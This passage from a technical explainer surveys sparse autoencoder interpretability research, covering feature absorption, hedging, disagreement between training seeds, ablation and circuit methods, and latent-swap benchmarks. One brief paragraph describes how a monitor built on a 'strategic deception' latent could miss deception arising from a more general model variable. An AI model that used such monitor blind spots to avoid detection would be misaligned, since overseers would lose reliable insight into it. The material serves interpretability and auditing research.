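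In experiments on artificial data, an SAE with four latents recovered four perpendicular features perfectly when the features occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. Even when the specific feature occurred with the general one only 95% of the time, the activation of the general feature's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty but limits the number of active latents. Using one fewer latent for this pair lets the SAE use another to reconstruct something else.

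### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose correct label they knew for every token. They chose the first letter of a word and prompted Gemma 2 2B to name it. They also trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, to detect each letter from labelled examples. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2.

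One SAE at layer 3 has a latent that seems to mean "begins with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's positives that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. A perfect detector scores 1.) But this latent is zero on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe correctly classifies it as beginning with S. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) However, its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the reconstruction.

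Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test, the effect almost vanished. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in a latent anyone would label "short".

They counted a token as a case of absorption if the main latents for its letter were all zero, the probe was right, and a single other latent pointing partly along the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

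The absorption count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weaker than it should be. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. How far the result extends to other concepts is even less certain. Every word has a first letter, so spelling has the hierarchy that causes absorption, but nobody knows how often absorption affects a concept such as deception.

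### Splitting and hedging

Widening a dictionary can also replace one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. One Gemma Scope SAE divides "begins with L" between a latent for capital L and one for lower-case l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because the two latents are easy to find and together cover the concept. Absorption is worse because the exceptions look arbitrary and nothing about the main latent reveals them. Still, splitting makes it hard to say how many variables the model has, since whether "begins with L" counts as one or two depends on the size of the SAE.

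Making the dictionary narrower causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces to the squared error instead of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the SAE has a single latent for both p and c from the earlier example, and p occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with c on another 10%. If the latent's direction is p, the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing c. If the direction tilts towards c, to 0.96p + 0.29c, the reconstruction is slightly wrong on every input that contains p, but the average squared error falls to 0.07. The single latent that minimizes squared error is therefore a mixture that matches neither variable.

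Hedging requires only that the features be correlated. When c is less likely to occur with p than without it, the latent picks up a negative amount of c. Raising the L1 penalty doesn't fix this case or the strict hierarchy, but it can help when the two features are only mildly positively correlated.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represented, the old decoder directions should move along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and compared the result with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried.

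Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow.

### When sparse data determine their dictionary

A sparse dictionary is unique under some conditions. Suppose every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most k dictionary directions, and any 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then no activation can have two different descriptions that each use at most k directions. If one did, subtracting one description from the other would give a sum of at most 2k directions, with nonzero weights, that equals zero, which independence rules out.

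This determines the latents once the dictionary is known, but the data must contain enough different combinations of directions to determine the dictionary too. By a standard theorem, the dictionary is unique among those of the same size, apart from the order, sign and length of its directions, if every set of k directions occurs in more than k samples with suitably varied strengths. The example of p and c breaks this condition because c never occurs without p. The data determine the line along p and the plane containing p and c, but other directions in that plane can replace c.

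The theorem requires an enormous amount of data. With 3,200 directions and 20 active at a time, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ possible sets of active directions. Other theorems need far fewer samples, but they typically assume that features occur roughly at random and that their directions overlap only slightly.

Language models probably violate most of these assumptions. Concepts come in hierarchies and tend to occur together. Nobody knows how many features a model has, and the hedging results suggest that even wide SAEs have too few latents. Activations may also contain parts that aren't sparse sums, as the experiments on reconstruction error showed.

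An SAE's simple encoder may fail to find the sparsest description even with the right dictionary, and training can settle in one of the loss function's many local minima. Even if everything went well, the theorem would guarantee only the directions that describe the activations most sparsely, regardless of which directions the later layers use.

### Experiments with known directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct 3,200 latents and L0 of 20. Any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so a typical activation has only one exact description with 20 latents.

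In one version of the experiment, all the directions were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, where a direction counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction is above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the directions, and the other three must have failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's advantage is somewhat surprising, because the number of active directions varied from sample to sample and BatchTopK is built to allow for that.

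In the second version, some directions were much more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. The most common could occur in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can miss many directions and still score well on reconstruction because some directions are active much more often than others. In this set-up, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so the rest contribute little to the squared error. TopK found about five times as many directions as the other designs, but its explained variance was no higher.

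The test is harsh in one respect, because it packs 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions. Each direction has a nearest neighbour at a cosine similarity of about 0.36, which makes them easy to confuse. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have about this much overlap if it represented a billion features. They also made the data more realistic by adding correlations and placing 10,880 of the features in hierarchies.

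Researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured how well each latent detected the feature it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled data reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their score shows that a weighted sum of the coordinates was enough to detect these features, so the information was available to the SAEs.

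Explained variance was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because it was using accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction.

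Matryoshka SAEs did badly in the first experiment but ranked first in the second, which didn't include plain TopK. The ranking evidently depends on the data, and we don't know which artificial data most resemble a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the linear representation hypothesis, since their data satisfy the hypothesis by construction. Their results show that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis is true, but not that it is true of language models, where the hypothesis may be false and the SAEs may fail as well. Their SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as the data had features, which made some hedging unavoidable. They chose this deliberately because they think real SAEs also have fewer latents than there are features.

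Matching decoder directions can also overstate how many features an SAE has recovered. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined 22 features of a small artificial model, each of which matched a latent's decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present, and in a badly trained one, 17 were never active. This can happen without any hierarchy among the features. The model sometimes stored two features in opposite directions, and a score that ignores the sign matches the same latent to both. Since a latent can't be negative, it responds to only one of them.

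### Different sizes and different training runs

Nobody knows the true directions for a language model, but researchers can check whether separately trained SAEs agree. If there is one correct dictionary and SAEs find it, they should agree. Agreement wouldn't prove that the dictionary is correct, because every SAE might absorb the same features in the same way.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in an SAE with 768 latents. Adding latents without a counterpart, such as one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. Adding latents with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction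 worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

This is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a big enough dictionary would converge on the true features, since a small dictionary would merely be incomplete. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger SAEs that resembled combinations of several latents in smaller ones. They use coloured shapes to illustrate why sparsity encourages such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, describing a coloured shape takes two active latents if each colour and each shape has its own latent (six in total), but only one if each combination has its own (nine in total). If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, a "blue square" latent also lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, exactly as in absorption, even though neither concept depends on the other.

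They looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

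The parts were also similar to the latents of a small SAE trained directly on activations. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes each latent. These results also don't show that GPT-2 computes with the parts instead of the whole, since a model could use both "Einstein" and "scientist".

SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. On an MLP in Pythia-160M,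 two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

Adding more training runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some latents that appeared in only one SAE also had accurate descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

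The exact percentages depend heavily on how the SAEs were trained, so they shouldn't be taken as properties of the models. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agreed more when they were trained for longer, had fewer latents, or used ReLU instead of TopK. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that agreement between seeds, under a stricter threshold of 0.9, had reached 20% after about 200 million activations and was still rising. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that only about 10% of latents matched between SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B with 150 million tokens. Some of the disagreement would presumably disappear with more training, as it did for the SAEs trained on a small arithmetic model.

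Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to local minima in the loss. The experiments are also consistent with many dictionaries being about equally good, in which case even careful training wouldn't single one out. Either way, we can't read one SAE's latents as a complete list of what the model represents. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating them as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

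### Structure of the data or of the model

Heimersheim argues in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* that even if every SAE learned the same dictionary, it might describe the text more than the model. SAEs compress activations, and activations carry patterns from the text that produced them. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies its input by a fixed random matrix. If the inputs are sparse sums of certain patterns, the activations are too, and an SAE may recover a direction for each pattern even though the network has learned nothing about them.

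Heimersheim gives the example of a language model trained on a large collection of text with Wikipedia removed. An SAE trained on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style. But this style wasn't in the model's training data, so there is no reason to expect the model to have a dedicated direction for it. Training the SAE on the model's own training text wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a concept can be common in that text without the model using it.

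Suppose an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk finds a latent for "strategic deception", but the model uses a more general variable, "power dynamics", and its activations for deceptive moves in these two games happen to fall along one direction. An auditor's monitor built on that latent would detect deception in these games but miss deception elsewhere that came from the same general variable.

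Heimersheim proposes a test in which someone is given five directions from an SAE and five invented ones with similar properties, and tries to pick out the SAE's directions using the model but not the dataset. This is possible in the toy models of superposition, because the weights visibly line up with the features. Heimersheim worries, but is not confident, that SAEs for language models would fail the test. Another way to investigate the question is to train SAEs on networks with random weights.

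The choice of training text affects what an SAE learns. Cho and colleagues trained some SAEs for Pythia-2.8B on text the model had generated and others on a dataset of instructions, which is unlike the model's training text. SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text and 13% when trained on the instructions. But for most of the other models they tried, ordinary web text gave slightly more agreement than self-generated text, so closeness to the model's own output isn't the only factor. Agreement between seeds also doesn't show whether the model uses the shared latents.

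One reply is that there may be no single right dictionary. The same activation can have several correct descriptions, just as a position on a map can be given by a grid reference or by a distance and a bearing. Dictionaries A and B are both correct in this way. A layer that reads p gets the same value from either, since in B the amount of p equals the first latent plus 1/√2 times the second. If different seeds give different but equivalent descriptions, their disagreement is not a cause for concern.

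*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It finds that latents that rarely recur across seeds still lie in nearly the same subspace each time. The SAEs seem to find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because we would expect SAEs that fit the same activations to cover the directions in which those activations vary most.

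The reply defends SAEs as descriptions of activations, which is enough for some purposes. Leask and colleagues, for example, suggest choosing whichever dictionary size works best for the task. But accepting it means giving up the claim that an individual latent is a model variable. A and B describe the activation equally well, yet someone who uses B's first latent to tell when the model is using p will be wrong whenever c is present. If the next layer reads only p, then p is a variable the model uses and (p + c)/√2 is not, but the activations alone can't show this. To find out, researchers have to examine the later layers' weights or change the activation and see how those layers respond.

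## Removing or swapping latents

An ablation tests a particular latent or set of latents, rather than the whole reconstruction that a splice tests. A researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, encodes the activation into latents, replaces the values of the chosen latents and changes the activation to match. The later layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the output with the original. The comparison might use task accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, or the difference in log-probability between two possible answers.

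The replacement value is usually zero or the latent's mean over some set of prompts, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a latent has the value 5 on every prompt in the test set. Setting it to zero removes five units of its decoder direction and may make the model's output much worse, while setting it to its mean over the test set changes nothing. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model uses how a latent's value varies between prompts, while zero ablation tests whether the model needs the latent on those prompts at all.

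Li and Subramani point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) that zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a network. It is less arbitrary for a sparse latent, which is zero on most tokens. But a latent for Arabic script is rarely zero in the middle of an Arabic sentence, so setting it to zero there may still produce an activation that never occurs in the model's normal operation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacing a value with zero and replacing it with its mean as different doses of the same intervention, and these doses can fall inside or outside the model's normal range.

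### Keeping the reconstruction error

An ablation should change the latent and nothing else. Let h be the activation (x in the earlier formulas), D the decoder matrix, b the decoder's constant vector and e the reconstruction error. By definition,

h = b + Dz + e

The edit changes the latents from z to z′ and leaves b and e as they were:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

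h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

To set one latent to zero, the researcher subtracts its decoder direction, multiplied by its value, from the original activation. If the researcher passes on only the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, the activation also loses the reconstruction error e, and any change in the output combines the effects of removing the latent and removing the error.

The small SAE from the first section shows how misleading it can be to leave out the error. Its input was (2.0, 0.3), its first latent had the value 1.6 and the direction (1, 0), and its error was (0.4, 0.3). Suppose again that the next layer computes ten times the second coordinate, which is 3 for the original activation. Removing the latent without keeping the error gives (0, 0) and an output of 0, which makes the latent look essential. Removing the latent but keeping the error gives (0.4, 0.3) and an output of 3, so the latent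 has no effect on the output and the whole drop came from the missing error.

Another solution is to compare the reconstruction with and without the latent, so that the error is missing from both. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does this in some experiments. It gives the right answer in the example, because both outputs are 0. But it measures the latent's effect on an activation that already lacks the error. If the next layer multiplied the two coordinates together, removing the latent from the original activation would lower the output from 0.6 to 0.12, but comparing the reconstructions would show no effect.

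But keeping the error can leave behind part of the variable the ablation was meant to remove. In the example, 0.4 units of the first coordinate remain after the ablation because they were part of the SAE's error. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that keeping the error doesn't guarantee an activation the model would naturally produce.

### When an ablation changes nothing

If removing a latent in this way makes the model worse at a task, the model needed that latent's contribution to do as well as it did on the tested inputs. This doesn't show that the model needs the latent on other inputs. It also doesn't show that the latent is specific to the task, because removing something the model needs for all text would also make it worse at the task.

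When an intervention changes nothing, it is much harder to draw a conclusion. The model may not use the latent, or another latent may be enough to produce the same output. Suppose two latents are active and the model gives the right answer if at least one of them is. Removing either one alone changes nothing, although the model uses both. The SAE may also have absorbed the variable into other latents, as it did when the latent for "short" carried the information that the word begins with S.

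Later layers can also compensate for the missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when a language model recalled facts, removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation on ordinary training text when individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) were removed. Part of this compensation comes from LayerNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard size, so removing one component makes the others larger.

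*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some apparent compensation is already present in the intact model. Some components normally counteract the one that the researcher removes. Removing it also weakens their opposing effect, so the output changes less than expected. Whether or not the compensation was already present, the size of an ablation's effect can understate how much the removed component contributed. These experiments removed heads and layers, and *The Hydra Effect* left open whether the same thing happens with features. A latent's effect passes through the same later layers, so there is no obvious reason to expect a different result.

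Removing a latent can affect a model without changing its accuracy. For example, accuracy stays the same if the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60. Researchers can detect such drops by measuring log-probabilities. They can also remove latents in groups, which catches some cases where one latent compensates for the loss of another.

### Circuits made of latents

A circuit is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from latents in Pythia-70M, using SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They treated each latent at each token position as a node in the model's computation. They also included each SAE's reconstruction error as a node, so that the nodes together reproduced the original activations exactly. The errors accounted for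 1–15% of the variance.

One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measure m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node is

effect = m("The teacher", with the node set to its value on "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

Running the model again for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which give the rate at which m changes as a node's value changes. If a latent is 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and m falls by 0.5 for each unit the latent increases, the estimated effect is −0.5 × (0 − 2) = 1. They scored error nodes the same way, except that the change is a vector. A single gradient underestimated some effects in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the two values. The circuit consists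 of the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

They then set every node outside the circuit to its mean and measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the average score with every node set to its mean. A circuit that preserves all of the model's performance scores 1. This score is much narrower than mechanistic faithfulness because it measures only how much of the behaviour survives. To test completeness, they removed the circuit and calculated the same score for everything else. A score near 0 means that little outside the circuit could produce the behaviour on its own.

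Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance on the agreement tasks, while preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates how well the latents do, because some of the nodes are error nodes, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, performance dropped severely. The latents did better on the completeness test, where removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required removing hundreds.

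The circuit examined in most detail handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun separates the subject from its verb. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and others promote the matching verb form. This algorithm is plausible, but the circuit was built with a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable. The resulting 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the readable explanation covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

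#### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to change what a classifier relies on. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. They found a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier, inspected each latent by hand and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted words associated with women or men. Their method, SHIFT, sets the latents judged irrelevant to zero.

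The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should agree with the gender labels about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
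| 55 latents removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is good evidence that the latents together carried most of the gender information the classifier was using, and that people could recognise them without labelled examples. Latents chosen by hand worked as well on average as latents chosen with gender labels. The comparison with neurons is weaker evidence, because removing 55 neurons may not remove as much of the activation as removing 55 latents. The experiment also tested the latents as a group, so it can't show that each one is a separate variable. Fifty-five latents could together carry gender information even if the model represented gender with a single direction.

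### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

A circuit can pass an ablation test because it contains components that every task needs. Li and Subramani therefore tested whether circuits are specific to a task and whether the same components recur across examples of that task. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

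A task's circuit consisted of the units whose gradient-based scores were in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples of the task. Reuse was the average share of an example's top 10% of units that belonged to the task's circuit. Specificity was the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs had a median reuse of 88.6% but a specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points, meaning that removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons had a gap of 29.4 points, but their median reuse was 3.9%. These results used zero ablation, and mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

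In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B with latents from Gemma Scope. They used one SAE with about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers and kept the reconstruction errors fixed during ablation. The latents behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated 28.3% more of the original accuracy than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The latent circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. However, the ablations left intact any information in the reconstruction errors, which contained up to 53% of the variance at some layers.

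Latents can be faithful even when their reuse across examples of a task is low. If a model has a separate variable for each name or number, different examples of a task should involve different latents. But when reuse is low, a list of the latents common to a task may leave out the ones that determine the answer.

Their result for indirect object identification (IOI) illustrates this. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Removing the 256 latents shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model performs the task without using SAE latents. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence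 template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. This explanation is reasonable, but each example's own set contained more than 1,000 latents, so some of the larger effect may come from removing more latents.

### Ablation with matched controls

Removing any large set of active latents is likely to hurt a model, so a targeted ablation needs a comparison with similar sets. Hoang and colleagues made this comparison for latents involved in in-context learning, which is a model's ability to follow a pattern or rule that appears only in the prompt. They used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents, and four tasks:

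- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
- giving the label that the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words
- applying invented rules such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after seeing a few examples.

For each task and SAE, they selected the latents that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples, and required this to hold across different prompts. This gave sets of 4 to 78 latents. They then removed each whole set at that position, keeping the reconstruction error. For each set, they also removed 20 control sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents were active. They used only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so the original accuracy was 100%. The table gives the accuracy after each ablation, with the average for the control sets in brackets.

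| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Assigned labels | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Invented rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and always by more than the average for the controls. The smallest difference from the controls was 2.6 points, but removing only nine latents from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the label task to 18.4%. The model depends on something in these latents that equally active latents don't provide.

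It is less clear what the selected latents represent, because they are active on nearly every example, whatever the correct answer. They might represent an operation such as "copy the word that came next", or they might only mark that an answer is due. Hoang and colleagues also point out that the result doesn't mean every latent in a set is necessary.

Two sets of latents matched one by one may still change the activation by different amounts, because decoder directions that point in similar ways add up to a longer vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They removed latents that were active both when a model answered a question directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Across five models and four sets of questions, this lowered the probability of the answer, while removing random sets or sets matched for the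 length of the total change had effects near zero. However, removing the same number of the most strongly active latents had a slightly larger effect, so it's hard to tell how much it matters that the latents were shared.

Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many different contexts and compared how the scores of all next tokens changed. The changes rarely had a consistent direction, and for latents involved in copying and rule-following they were mostly scattered. This is not necessarily evidence against those latents, because a variable that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of a different word in each prompt. But a list of the tokens a latent promotes in one context can therefore be a poor description of its role.

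### Swapping values between inputs

Ablating a latent mainly shows that the model's output gets worse, which can happen for many reasons. Swapping a latent's value between two inputs allows a more specific prediction. Suppose some latents represent the country a city is in. If a researcher runs the model on a prompt about Paris but gives those latents the values they have for Tokyo, the model should output that Paris is in Japan but still output that people in Paris speak French. Random damage is unlikely to produce this combination of answers.

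*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a benchmark covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, the attributes are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to its value for the other input ("Japan"). The isolation score is the share that leave the model's answers about other attributes unchanged ("French"). The final score is the average of the two. Both scores are needed because replacing the whole activation can change the country, but it changes the other attributes too.

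Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B. On entities not seen in training, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%, an SAE with 16,384 latents scored 48.6%, and a method that learns a subspace directly from the results of swaps scored 60.1%. The gap between the last two was larger on new prompt templates, where the SAE scored 46.8% and the subspace method scored 65.6%.

The SAE was therefore better than no separation but well behind the best supervised method. Part of the gap is due to the set-up. The supervised method, unlike the SAE, was trained on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues chose the SAE's latents with a linear classifier, which finds latents that track an attribute whether or not the model uses them. They also passed on the edited reconstruction without adding the error back, so reconstruction damage could lower the SAE's scores.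 A perfect score may be impossible for any method, since all the supervised methods had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, such as country and language. The model may not represent these attributes separately.

SAEBench includes a later version of the test that learns which latents to swap. Hoang and colleagues used it to find latents for the country a city is in, using SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. It selected 2,828 latents in the TopK SAE, 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in the ReLU SAE. We would expect more than one, because different countries can have different latents, but a dictionary in which each latent was a separate variable of the model would need far fewer than these.

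A successful swap isn't conclusive either, because it can work through a route the model doesn't normally use, as in the three-coordinate example in the first section. Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random dictionaries can do about as well as trained ones at this kind of editing.

### Comparison with dictionaries built from known variables

IOI is a useful test for SAEs because researchers had already worked out, without SAEs, roughly how GPT-2 Small does it. The model detects which name appears twice and where, then uses this to avoid that name and copy the other one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used this knowledge in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* to build a supervised dictionary with three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first.

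To compute the vector for an attribute value, such as "the other name is Mary", a researcher subtracts the average activation over all prompts from the average over prompts with that value. Adding a prompt's three vectors to the overall average approximates that prompt's activation. To change "Mary" to "Alex", the researcher subtracts the "Mary" vector and adds the "Alex" vector.

Makelov and colleagues first tested whole reconstructions in two ways. The sufficiency test splices in the reconstruction and measures the difference in log-probability between the two names. The necessity test replaces the reconstruction with the average activation and keeps only the error. If the error still contained useful information, performance would fall less than it does when the average replaces the entire activation. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did well on both tests when trained on IOI prompts, but not when trained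 on general web text.

Makelov and colleagues tested individual latents by removing one and adding another to edit an attribute. They searched for the two latents whose swap brought the activation closest to its value on a prompt with the desired attribute. This did not require an SAE to have one latent for each attribute value, since other decompositions might work as well. They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the real activation from that prompt.

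An SAE could pass this test by having one latent for every combination of names and positions, about 100,000 in all. Swapping a single latent would then replace the entire activation without separating the names and positions from one another. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed and compared this with the supervised dictionary.

ReLU SAEs were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, were competitive with it, and TopK SAEs even more so. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse than a trained one, so training the directions helped. An earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), had concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries, and the newer designs account for much of the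 difference between the two versions' conclusions. The earlier version also reported that SAEs tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant attributes, even when the difference in strength was small, and that they split binary attributes into many latents with no clear meaning.

The positive result shows that an SAE can separate variables that independent evidence suggests the model uses, but the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained on prompts from the task itself, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, to match the three attributes. For each edit, the search could also use the activation from the desired prompt to choose latents. Results were weaker when Makelov and colleagues chose latents by how well each latent matched an attribute, which is closer to what someone relying on labels would do. An auditor looking for an unknown variable would usually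 have only an SAE trained on general text, and such SAEs also did worse at editing.

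## Steering with latents

Steering increases a latent's contribution to an activation, whereas ablation removes it. Researchers often increase the contribution far beyond what the model would produce by itself, then read what the model writes. They usually label a latent by looking only at text that activates it, so if the label also predicts the effect of steering, that is new evidence for the label.

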